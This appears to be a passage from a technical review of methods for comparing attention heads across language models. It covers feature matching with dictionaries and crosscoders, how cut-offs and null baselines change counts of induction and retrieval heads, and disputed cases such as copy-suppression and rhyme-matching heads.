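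### Matching features between two models

Comparing heads in two models through their features takes seven steps:

1. Train a dictionary on the attention outputs of a layer in each model, using the same text, dictionary size and number of active features.
2. Run both models on a new text and align their tokens.
3. Correlate the activations of every feature in one dictionary with those of every feature in the other.
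4. Match the features by best match or one-to-one assignment, as for heads.
5. Remove features that are almost never active, features that respond only to padding or punctuation, and pairs below a cut-off.
6. Shuffle the pairs and recalculate the similarity to get a null baseline.
7. Trace both features in each remaining pair to heads.

The main comparisons of language models so far used the residual stream. All earlier layers contribute to it, so step 7 was not possible. The results show how well feature matching works, but not whether heads correspond.

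In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues matched residual-stream features in eight pairs of models. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. They then removed pairs that responded to padding, spaces or punctuation, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. This left 10–30% of the pairs in most comparisons and 7% in one comparison between two Llama models.

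For the remaining pairs, a score from 0 to 1 measured how well linear transformations could line up the two sets of feature directions. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, while random pairings of the same features scored 0.009. This is strong evidence that the two sets have a similar arrangement, but only for the minority of features that survived the filters. The filtering also raised the scores considerably.

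The random baseline also depends on how many features one compares. In two Pythia models, 228 features related to time scored 0.59, against 0.05 for random pairings, and 24 features related to emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. These baselines only shuffle finished pairs. As with heads, a full baseline would also have to repeat the search for the best match.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, a model without attention heads. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features after every layer, then searched all of Mamba for the feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, and more than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95. They found almost no similarity between individual neurons in the two models.

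Two reference comparisons help interpret the average of 0.74 between architectures. The average was 0.76 between Pythia and another Pythia trained from a different seed, and 0.81 between two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 therefore appears even when the model is compared with itself. Changing the seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more.

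High correlations were most common for simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Pairs of more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The features in these pairs often responded to the same theme but differed in which examples activated them most. A strict cut-off would therefore keep mostly word detectors and lose the more abstract features.

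The result also depends on the measure of similarity. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also compared residual-stream features in Mamba-130M with those in a Pythia model, this time Pythia-70M. Nagaraj used Jaccard similarity and reports that 99.98% of the Mamba features cluster towards the upper end of the alignment range. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one, so it ignores how strong the activations are. If two features activate only on the same three tokens in a long text, one with strengths 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 3, 2 and 1, their Jaccard similarity is 1 but their correlation is only about 0.71. The 99.98% and 30% figures therefore measure different things.

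### One dictionary for several models

One can train a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with the residual streams of four models of about a billion parameters from different families. Because the models had different tokenizers, the researchers divided each text at the points where every model's tokens so far decoded to the same string, and compared the activations at the last token of each stretch. If one model splits "Wednesday" into three tokens and another keeps it whole, the comparison pairs the last of the three with the single token.

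The features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features from separate dictionaries matched afterwards. This is partly because training optimizes the features to reconstruct one model's activations from another's. Descriptions of the features also carried over well between models, although training did not directly optimize for this.

Ognev and colleagues conclude that two models can associate a feature with similar contexts but use it differently. They scored each feature's relation to the models' inputs and its effect on their outputs, and the scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48 between models.

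A related method, the crosscoder, encodes the activations of several models into one set of features and gives each model its own direction for every feature. With two models, A and B, the length of a feature's direction in A divided by the sum of its lengths in both models is close to 0.5 for a shared feature and 1 for a feature found only in A. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that training favours shared features because they reduce the error in both models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an opposite bias, in which a common sparsity penalty (L1) can make shared features look specific to one model. Fixing the number of active features avoids that penalty.

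A crosscoder trained on attention outputs would be well suited to comparing heads. A shared feature has a direction in each model, and one could split each direction by head to see which heads supply the feature in both models.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

Dictionaries trained on the same data can differ considerably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched features by the vectors that detect them or by the directions they write, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for an MLP in Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 features.

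Larger dictionaries and those with more active features generally overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries with that penalty, had found more than 90% of features in common. The match rate between two models can therefore rise or fall without any change in the models. If two dictionaries for one model share 42% of their features, a rate of 40% between two models may be close to the most that the method could detect. Every comparison needs a second dictionary for at least one of the models to show that limit.

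*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. On average, a feature reappeared in another dictionary about 75% of the time, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The recurring features carried most of the useful information. Removing them harmed the dictionary's approximation of the residual stream and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A match rate that weights every feature equally can therefore understate how much of the output two dictionaries represent in the same way.

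The unstable features were not just noise, because as a group they covered similar regions of the activation space in every run. For example, one dictionary might have four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another might have these four:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every feature in the second set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the first, so none would match at a cut-off of 0.7, although both sets span the same space. When individual features fail to match, it is worth comparing the spaces they span before concluding that the models differ.

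These stability studies used MLP outputs and residual streams, so their exact figures may not apply to attention outputs. Another problem is that most features in a dictionary for attention outputs can end up inactive. If 4,000 of 16,000 features are ever active and 2,000 of those match, the match rate is 50% among active features but 12.5% across the whole dictionary.

### When one job becomes hundreds of features

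An induction head can copy almost any token, but a dictionary feature writes in only one direction, so copying is split across many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds in their two-layer model, each for a particular token, such as a feature for predicting "board" by induction. Succession is split similarly, for example into the mod-10 features for last digits. If one model's dictionary has 300 induction features and another's has 100, a one-to-one assignment leaves at least 200 unmatched, even if a single head in each model produces all of that model's induction features.

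When one behaviour is split across many features, grouping features by the heads they use can bring them back together. Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 features on a layer of an 18-layer transformer, each of which moved information using its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many had almost identical weights. Comparing such groups between models is more informative than comparing feature counts. However, there is no natural number of groups. Group sizes followed a smooth power law however many groups the researchers chose, so there was no clear divide between narrow behaviours and broad ones such as copying.

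The same preliminary work by Jermyn and colleagues suggests that many functions are spread across heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Functions may also be spread across layers. A dictionary trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error. Matching one layer at a time could therefore miss part of a function or count it twice.

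### Low-rank sparse attention

A dictionary splits up what the heads write but leaves out how they decide where to attend. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer with thousands of small attention units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained about 6,000 units for each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M and 32,000 for each 32-head layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each unit has an attention pattern A(i, j), but reads and writes only one direction:

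activation(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) (w_v · x_j), output(i) = activation(i) × w_o

At each token, only the most active units contribute, 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training makes their combined output as close as possible to the original layer's. Every unit has an attention pattern, so it can be given a previous-token or prefix-matching score like an ordinary head.

The units included narrower versions of induction, successor, name-mover and copy-suppression heads. The researchers traced each unit to the original heads by counting how many heads it took to account for 90% of the unit's output. In Pythia-160M, it took one head for about half of the units, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. A unit that performs induction for the word "you" came almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, although 5.0 had more than six times the effect of 5.7 on induction overall.

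Lorsa still has the splitting problem, with separate units for induction with last names, with abbreviations and in Italian, for example. The units aren't fully independent either, because groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B share the weights that determine where they attend. When He and colleagues tried giving the units smaller query and key circuits, performance fell sharply. Most units were inactive, and the method analyses one layer at a time. An early search failed to find units that work together across layers, as previous-token and induction heads do.

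### From matched features to matched heads

Mamba's features matched Pythia's almost as well as those of another Pythia model did, even though Mamba has no attention heads. Matched residual-stream features therefore cannot show that two models have matching heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues had to trace the mechanism separately, with path patching, to compare induction. In a transformer, a previous-token head stores information about token A at the position of the token B that follows it. In Mamba, a component that combines neighbouring tokens merges A and B at the position after B, and layer 17's memory carries the result forward. The two models use the same general algorithm but implement it with different components, which fits weak universality.

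Matched attention-output features are closer to evidence about heads, provided that they trace to the same heads consistently. Suppose that head X in one model supplies most of 20 features, and 16 of them have a good match in a 12-head layer of another model. What this implies depends on which heads supply the 16 partners:

| Heads behind the 16 partners | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Head Y supplies 14, and nearly all of Y's features match those of X | X and Y write much the same information and may be counterparts |
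| Head Y supplies 14, but 26 of its 40 features match those of other heads | X does one of Y's jobs |
| Four heads supply four each | The layers carry the same information but divide it among their heads differently |

If the second model's features were spread evenly over its 12 heads, shuffling the pairs would assign an average of about 1.3 of the 16 partners to Y, so 14 would be far above chance. If Y supplied 30% of the layer's features, shuffling would assign it about 5 on average.

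Even the first row does not prove that X and Y are induction heads. The features describe what the heads write, and two heads can write the same thing for different reasons. One might signal "board" after "black" because the text contained "blackboard" earlier, and the other because the two tokens often go together. Their features could match closely on ordinary text, so we still need a test on repeated random tokens to tell the heads apart.

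## Setting the cut-off and counting heads

The tests described so far give each head a score. Before researchers can say that a model has seven induction heads, or none, they have to decide how high a head must score to count as one. They set this cut-off in at least six ways. With some of them, researchers will count heads as members of a type in any model, even one where no head performs that function.

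### Six rules and two models

Suppose model A has 144 heads and model B has 1,024. A researcher runs both on 50 random tokens followed by a copy of the same tokens. On this input, a head with uniform attention has a prefix-matching score of 0.014. Four heads in model A clearly match prefixes, with scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.20. The other 140 heads in model A and all the heads in model B have meaningless scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.028.

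| Rule | Heads found in A | Heads found in B | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score: at least 0.30 | 3 | 0 | Every member has at least this score |
| Multiple of a baseline: at least 10 times uniform attention | 4 | 0 | Every member beats the baseline by this factor |
| Significance: above 99% of meaningless scores | About 5 | About 10 | About 1% of irrelevant heads pass |
| Percentile: the top 5% | 7 | 51 | 5% of the heads pass in every model |
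| Top k: the ten highest scores | 10 | 10 | Ten heads pass in every model |
| Above average | 4 | 512 | At least one head passes unless all scores are equal |

Only the fixed score and the multiple of a baseline give the right answer for model B. The above-average rule does worst. In model A, the four strong heads pull the average above every other head's score, so only those four pass. Model B has no strong heads, so half its heads score above the average and pass. Tigges and colleagues used an above-average rule for some head types in Pythia, but not on its own.

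Percentile and top-k rules are still useful for choosing which heads to study. Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score because they wanted to ablate the same share of heads in each model. But every model has a top 3%, including one with random weights, so such a rule cannot show that a type exists in every model.

### Two percentile tests at once

Requiring a head to pass two percentile tests is stricter than requiring it to pass one. If two 95th-percentile tests were independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,024 ≈ 2.6 heads would pass both on average in a model with 1,024 heads.

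*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* applied this double rule for prefix matching and copying to two other models as well as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Model | Heads | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 1.7 | 5 |

If the two scores were unrelated, the chance of seven or more heads passing on both would be about 1% in the Llama model, and the chance of five or more would be about 2% in the Gemma model. Fifteen in the Mistral model would be almost impossible. This is good evidence that prefix matching and copying tend to occur in the same heads, but it doesn't show how many of the seven heads in the Llama model are induction heads. Some of the overlap could also have another cause, such as a tendency for both scores to be higher in later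 layers.

Unlike a single percentile rule, the double rule can select no heads, but this rarely happens in a large model. Even if the two scores were unrelated, at least one head would pass both tests in about 93% of models with 1,024 heads and 30% of models with 144. Finding a few heads this way in every large model would therefore be weak evidence that the type is universal.

The sycophancy study was instead meant to check that the heads carrying a user's stated opinion were not simply induction heads. A lenient cut-off is suitable for ruling heads out, because a head that fails it would also fail a stricter one. But the result depended on requiring both prefix matching and copying. With prefix matching alone, 5 of the 20 opinion heads in the Mistral model would have been classed as induction heads, because they were in the top 5% on that test, when one would be expected by chance. None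 of them passed the copying test.

### Fixed scores

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a fixed cut-off score to identify retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long text. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of irrelevant text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. As the model repeated the sentence, a head got credit for a token if its largest attention weight was on that token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens it got credit for, averaged over about 600 tests. Heads scoring above 0.1 counted as retrieval heads.

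By this rule, about 3–6% of the heads in each model were retrieval heads, while 45–73% scored zero. The paper's abstract puts the share of retrieval heads below 5%, but a figure caption uses that number for heads scoring above 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 3–6% would be roughly 31 to 61 heads. Only 12 heads in a long-context version of that model retrieved at least one token in every test.

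The 0.1 cut-off is far above chance, because a head that picked one of thousands of tokens at random would almost never pick the right one. But it is low for classifying a head by what it does, since a head can pass by retrieving one token in ten. An induction head could also pass, and raising the cut-off would not separate induction heads from retrieval heads. While the model repeats the hidden sentence, the next token to generate is the one that followed the current token earlier, which is where an induction head attends.

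*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) instead describes retrieval heads as the heads with the highest retrieval scores. That makes the claim that all models have retrieval heads true by definition. Under the 0.1 rule, the claim could have turned out to be false, because some model might have had no head above the cut-off.

A fixed cut-off is also stricter on some texts than on others. Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 31, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, with the highest at 0.98. Their test text was a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated to make four copies. Uniform attention would score 0.016 on that text, so 0.3 is about 19 times the uniform score. On two copies of 1,000 tokens, 0.3 would be more than 400 times the uniform score, and probably fewer heads would reach it.

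A single test item can decide whether a model is counted as having any heads of a given type. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it gets at least 15% of the word pairs right. They found no heads for the relation from an object to its category, such as "tiger" to "animal", in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in Llama-3.1-70B. But the best head in the smaller model scored 0.15 after rounding. The test has 62 pairs, so this head must have got nine right, or 14.5%, and one more would have put it over the cut-off.

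### Multiples of a baseline

Dividing by a baseline is one way to adjust for the length of the text. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defines a head's selectivity as

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1/(T − k))

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. Xu assigns a head to a type if its selectivity is at least 30. To include heads in the group to be ablated, Xu requires at least 50 for induction and 100 for previous-token attention. On Xu's 256-token sequences with one target, the baseline is 1/255, and the three cut-offs correspond to attention weights of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.39.

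A cut-off set as a multiple of the baseline also depends on text length, but in the opposite direction from a fixed score. To reach 50 times the baseline, a head needs an attention weight of about 0.50 on a text of 101 tokens but only 0.025 on one of 2,001 tokens, and no head could reach that multiple on a 40-token text.

The definition also cannot produce all of Xu's results. No attention weight can exceed 1, so the highest possible selectivity on these sequences is 255, but Xu reports one previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776 and another with 98 million. When examining a smaller model, Xu divides by the head's own average attention to other positions, and a similar baseline probably produced these values. With that baseline, a head that gave the previous token 0.99 of its attention would have a selectivity of about 25,000, and one that gave it 0.999 would have about 250,000,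 even though the two heads behave almost identically.

With a baseline of this kind, selectivity also depends on whether the average over other positions includes the first token. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, 0.01 to the induction target and 0.04 in total to the other 254 tokens. If the average includes the first token, the head's selectivity for induction is only 2.6. If the average leaves it out, the selectivity is 64, and the head passes a cut-off of 50 even though only 1% of its attention is on the target. A paper that reports a multiple therefore has to define its baseline exactly.

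### Significance and the number of heads

A significance rule sets the cut-off at a score that irrelevant heads rarely reach. But "rarely" applies to each head separately, and large models have many heads. If an irrelevant head passes with probability p, and the heads are independent, the chance that at least one of n irrelevant heads passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, the chance rises quickly with the number of heads:

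| Heads in the model | Chance that at least one irrelevant head passes |
|---|---|
| 144 | 13% |
| 1,024 | 64% |
| 5,120 | 99% |

Someone who tested many models of each size would find the supposed type in 13% of the small ones and nearly all of the largest. The type would seem to emerge with scale, even if no model had a real member of it. To keep the chance of one or more false positives at 5% in a model with 1,024 heads, p has to be about 0.00005. Estimating a probability this small directly takes at least 20,000 random samples, and preferably several times as many.

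Heads are not fully independent, since several heads in one layer may favour the same position and pass or fail together. This makes a false finding less likely overall, but when one occurs it may involve several heads.

A head's score can also be statistically significant but weak. To get null scores, Xu scored heads on a randomly chosen position instead of the induction target, and repeated this 500 times for each model. Xu then counted the heads whose real score was above the 99th percentile of the null scores. The table compares this count with the number of heads that reached 50 times the baseline. OLMo 1B and OLMoE are open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMoE uses only some of its MLPs for each token. The counts in the third column were calculated from Xu's percentages.

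| Model | Heads | Above the 99th percentile of the null | At least 50 times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 71 | 11 |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 70 | 4 |

OLMoE has nearly six times as many induction heads as OLMo 1B when heads are counted by significance, but only one more when they are counted by their multiple of the baseline. Most of the extra heads probably have a weak tendency towards induction. According to Xu, twice the baseline is above the null threshold in every model, and on 256 tokens that is less than 1% of a head's attention. However, Xu's figures are not fully consistent. They put at least 21% of the heads in each model above twice the baseline, which is impossible for OLMo 1B if only 4.7% of its heads exceed the null threshold, which is lower.

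### Two criteria with the same name

Even with a fixed cut-off, the count depends on which position the researcher scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. Each prompt consisted of five tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and the first five tokens again, so the model should continue with the target. For each of the models' 1,088 heads, they measured the attention from the last token.

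Their main classification calls a head an induction head if it gives at least 0.15 of its attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. They point out that this is really the duplicate-token pattern, one position before the induction target. About 27 heads are labelled using this criterion, while 100 show the true induction pattern at the same cut-off. In Pythia-1.4B, the counts are 7 and 25. The duplicate-token counts are also smaller because a head was normally labelled only if one kind of attention stood out clearly from its others.

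The cut-off of 0.15 is lenient for such short prompts. They have 21 tokens, so 0.15 is only about three times uniform attention, and no head could reach 50 times uniform attention.

Makou and colleagues also use "universal" in an unusual sense, to describe a connection that appears in the circuits for all five conditions they tested in the same model. Four of the conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rarer to more common, and the fifth was a control that mixed words from all four bands. An automated method found the circuit behind the copying in each condition. All 25 heads with the induction pattern in Pythia-1.4B are universal in this sense, which means that the model uses them for both rarer and more common words, but not that other models have counterparts of these heads.

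### One label or several

Researchers also have to decide whether a head can belong to more than one type. Xu first gave each head only the label for which its selectivity was highest. This produced a single induction head among the 80 heads Xu examined in Pythia-410M. Xu then counted every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50, whatever its other scores, and found 11 in the whole model.

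One of these was head 11.14, with a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Under the one-label rule, it counts only as a first-token head. But removing it alone halved the model's accuracy on the induction test, so leaving it out of the induction heads would have missed an important part of that function.

The problem gets worse in models with many attention sinks. In the three models with about a billion active parameters that Xu tested, the strongest type for 54–78% of the heads was attention to the first token. Induction heads would look rarer in one of these models than in a model with fewer sinks, even if the same number of heads performed induction in both.

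### How the rule inflates or deflates universality

A loose rule counts heads that do not perform the function. These errors make it easier to conclude that every model has the type, because that conclusion requires only one passing head per model. A loose percentile rule also makes models look more alike, because it gives every model the same share of members.

A strict rule misses real members, so some models will seem to lack a type they have. Suppose 20 models each have an induction head, and a test recognises it 95% of the time. The test would find the head in all 20 models only 36% of the time, so the researcher would probably report that at least one model lacks it. GPT-2 Large has no successor heads at a cut-off of one half, but it may still have heads that favour successors.

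The study by Makou and colleagues shows how much a strict definition of "shared" can leave out. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. The strict definition alone might have suggested that the model mostly uses different mechanisms for different words.

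Occasional misses by the search method can produce this kind of result. If the method finds a needed connection 90% of the time, it will find it in all five conditions only 59% of the time, but in at least three of them 99% of the time. Requiring a match in every training run or every model lowers counts of heads in the same way, and the requirement gets harder to meet with each added model.

### Count, share and best score

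Studies of how a type changes with model size can report the number of heads, their share of all heads, or the score of the best one. These can move in different directions. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, with Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120, using the scores of Elhelo and Geva:

| Relation | Number of heads, 8B → 70B | Share of heads | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 5 → 26 | 0.5% → 0.5% | 0.49 → 0.87 |
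| Word to first letter | 15 → 19 | 1.5% → 0.4% | 0.89 → 0.95 |
| Adjective to comparative | 8 → 25 | 0.8% → 0.5% | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Noun to pronoun | 8 → 12 | 0.8% → 0.2% | 0.57 → 0.33 |

The larger model has more heads for all four relations. Those heads make up a smaller share of its total for three of the relations, and its best score is higher for two and lower for two. For nouns and pronouns, it would be accurate to report that the larger model has more heads for the relation, that a smaller share of its heads serve it, or that its best head scores lower.

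The number of heads that pass the cut-off tends to rise with model size because a larger model has more heads that could pass. If a function needs about the same number of heads in every model, the share of heads that perform it falls as the total grows. The best score depends on a single head and can rise by luck alone. If the scores of heads that don't perform the function follow a bell curve, the highest will be about 2.6 standard deviations above average among 144 heads, 3.2 among 1,024 and 3.7 among 5,120. The best score can also fall when a larger model spreads the function over more heads.

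In Xu's study, Pythia-410M seems to have divided induction among more heads than a smaller model with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters. Pythia-410M had 11 induction heads with a selectivity of at least 50, and the smaller model had six. Those heads were a smaller share of all heads in Pythia-410M (2.9%, compared with 4.2%), and its best head had a selectivity of 203, compared with 681. Removing all 11 heads reduced Pythia-410M's accuracy on the induction test to zero. Someone who compared only the best heads would have concluded that induction gets weaker with size. The two models had different training data, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

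The number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of heads. Pythia-1B has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but only a third as many heads. From Pythia-410M to Pythia-1B, the number of induction heads falls from 11 to 3, but their share of all heads falls only from 2.9% to 2.3%.

The selection rule can also keep a share similar across models. Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of different sizes. Xu ranked heads by how varied their outputs were over training and took the top 30 in each of two 144-head models and the top 80 in a 384-head model, which is 20.8% of the heads in each case. Xu then counted how many of these heads had a selectivity of at least 30 for any of six attention patterns. The results were 28, 27 and 65 heads, or 19.4%, 18.8% and 16.9% of all heads in each model.

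But 30 of 144 and 80 of 384 are both 20.8%, so no model could have scored higher than that. If Xu had taken half as many heads, the shares could not have exceeded 10.4%. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu also found that 29 heads (20.1%) favoured the first token with a selectivity of at least 30. None of these is among the 28 specialised heads, so at least 57 of the model's 144 heads (40%) pass Xu's test for some attention pattern.

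Xu sees support for the figure in the null test for induction, which 18.1% of the heads in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M passed. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the figure includes heads with any of six patterns, while the null test detects heads with some tendency towards induction. In the three larger models, between 4.7% and 27.3% of heads passed the test, so Xu limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale.

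### Showing all the scores

The simplest remedy is to plot every head's score before choosing a cut-off. If most heads score near zero and a few score far higher, any cut-off in the gap gives the same count, as with the successor head in Pythia-1.4B.

Often no gap in the scores separates a small group of high-scoring heads from the rest. Elhelo and Geva found that heads implement a given relation to widely varying degrees, so any count depends partly on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Reporting that "twelve heads score above 0.15, four above 0.30 and one above 0.50" is more informative than reporting that "the model has twelve such heads".

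### Trying several cut-offs

When there is no gap, the researcher can repeat the analysis with a range of cut-offs and check whether the conclusion changes. Xu did this with the induction heads of three models, removing all heads above each cut-off and measuring accuracy on the induction test:

- **OLMoE** has the same four heads at cut-offs of 30 and 50, and removing them reduces accuracy to zero. A cut-off of 100 selects three of them, which account for nearly all of the effect.
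- **OLMo 1B** has two heads above 100, and removing them already has almost the full effect.
- **Pythia-1B** has 3 heads above 50, 6 above 30 and 11 above 10. Accuracy falls a little further with each group, and there is no natural place to stop.

At a cut-off of 50, the three models look similar, with four, three and three induction heads. But the sweep suggests that induction is spread over more heads in Pythia-1B than in the other two.

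The evidence for this is limited because the models did badly on the test even before the removal. OLMo 1B got only 20 of the 2,000 examples right (1%) before the removal and one after it. Pythia-1B started at 4%. When Xu removed 11 random heads from the same layers of Pythia-1B as the group of 11, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36% depending on the heads chosen. A test that the intact models usually passed would give more reliable evidence.

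A conclusion can hold across different cut-offs even when the labels of individual heads change. Makou and colleagues halved and doubled their cut-offs, which changed 7–35% of the head labels, so the number of previous-token heads in their study is uncertain. But their claim that these heads are especially common in the part of the circuit shared by all conditions held in direction for all 25 combinations of model and cut-off, and was statistically significant in 20.

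### Matching the null to the number of heads

A null baseline should have as many heads as the model, so that both sets have the same number of chances to produce a high score. To test whether the model has at least one head of a given type, the researcher should compare the model's highest score with the highest null score. To judge a count, the researcher should apply the same cut-off to both sets and compare how many heads pass.

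Elhelo and Geva generated one random matrix for every real head. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed the cut-off, compared with 250 real heads. That total is far above chance, but the counts for some individual relations are not. Only four heads passed for giving a word's first letter, and one for forming a compound such as "hotdog" from "hot". With five false positives expected across all relations, these small counts are weak evidence.

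For attention scores, one can run the same heads on a non-repeating text of the same length and measure attention to the positions where the targets would have been. This gives each head its own null score. Unlike choosing a random target position, it also accounts for heads that favour a certain distance. If 31 heads exceed the cut-off on the repeated text and 2 on the non-repeating text, about 6% of the 31 are probably false positives.

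The null only sets a minimum for the cut-off. Elhelo and Geva note that the random matrices would also have justified a cut-off below 15%. They chose 15% so that a head would count as implementing a relation only if it covered a substantial part of it, which is a judgement about what "implements" means and not a statistical result.

### Testing the cut-off on other models

Adjusting a cut-off until every model has a few heads of a given type doesn't show that the type is universal. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the cut-off on one set of models and applying it unchanged to another. Xu partly did this, taking the induction cut-off of 50 from Pythia-410M, where removing all the heads above it eliminated the ability. The same cut-off captured 94–100% of the effect that the later sweep found in the three larger models.

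No model in one set should be closely related to a model in the other. Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval scores of a base model and a model trained further from it correlated above 0.8, because the same heads kept the same role. If the base model helps to set the cut-off, its descendant will almost certainly pass. Their models come from four families, so testing them is closer to running four independent tests than one per model. If only half of all families had retrieval heads, four families chosen at random would all have them about 6% of the time.

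Claims about most models need a much larger test set. Suppose the claim is that at least 90% of models have an induction head above a stated cut-off. If the true figure were slightly below 90%, 20 independent models would still all pass about 12% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, 29 models would have to be tested and all pass.

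## Judging disputed cases and reporting the result

Even with a well-chosen cut-off, some heads pass one test for a type and fail another. Whether such a head counts as that type depends on the claim being made. Most of the known disputes concern induction heads, because researchers have tested them in the most ways.

### Heads that match prefixes but do not copy

Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that scored well on prefix matching but below zero on copying. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and did not count them as induction heads. That is the right decision for a claim about heads that continue repeated sequences, though the same heads would count for a claim about attention patterns alone.

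The copying score does not count decreases in logits, so the negative score does not prove that the heads lower the attended token's logit. McDougall and colleagues measured these decreases directly from the weights of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. On web text, the same was true in 78.2% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

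They also compared heads in GPT-2 and Pythia models on two tests. One measured how much a head lowers the prediction for the repeated token in random text, and the other measured how much it lowers the prediction for the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 scored highest in GPT-2 small on both tests. This suggests that anti-copying heads and negative name movers both perform copy suppression.

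If so, the high prefix-matching scores may be misleading. In the sequence A B … A, earlier induction heads have already raised the logit of B, and that alone would make a copy-suppression head attend to B, even if it doesn't match prefixes itself. Removing the induction heads would distinguish the two explanations, because only a head that does its own prefix matching should still attend to B. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers entirely control what the negative heads do. Supporting a claim that anti-copying heads in two models share a mechanism would require a test like this in both models.

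### A head that matches by sound

One head that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude Haiku 3.5 responds to rhyme. In one text, a line ended in "dream" and a later line in "gleam". At the end of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before.

Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of dictionary features. The strongest pair linked an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break after an "ee" sound. In the head's output, the strongest pair linked a line break at the attended position to the prediction of a line break, just as in a literal induction head. The head therefore finds matches by an unusual rule but copies in the ordinary way.

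This head should count towards a claim that two models have heads that find a similar earlier context and copy what came next, but it should count towards a claim about literal repetition only if it also passes the test on random tokens. It might pass, because it also attends to the token after an earlier "I'm" when "I'm" comes up again. The breakdown describes a single example, so a useful further test would be to replace "dream" with a non-rhyming word and see whether the attention disappears.

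A head that goes beyond literal matching can have a higher prefix-matching score than one that copies literally. Olsson and colleagues gave one head lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions. It scored 0.94 on prefix matching, while the head they chose to illustrate literal copying scored 0.75.

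### Heads that copy whole words

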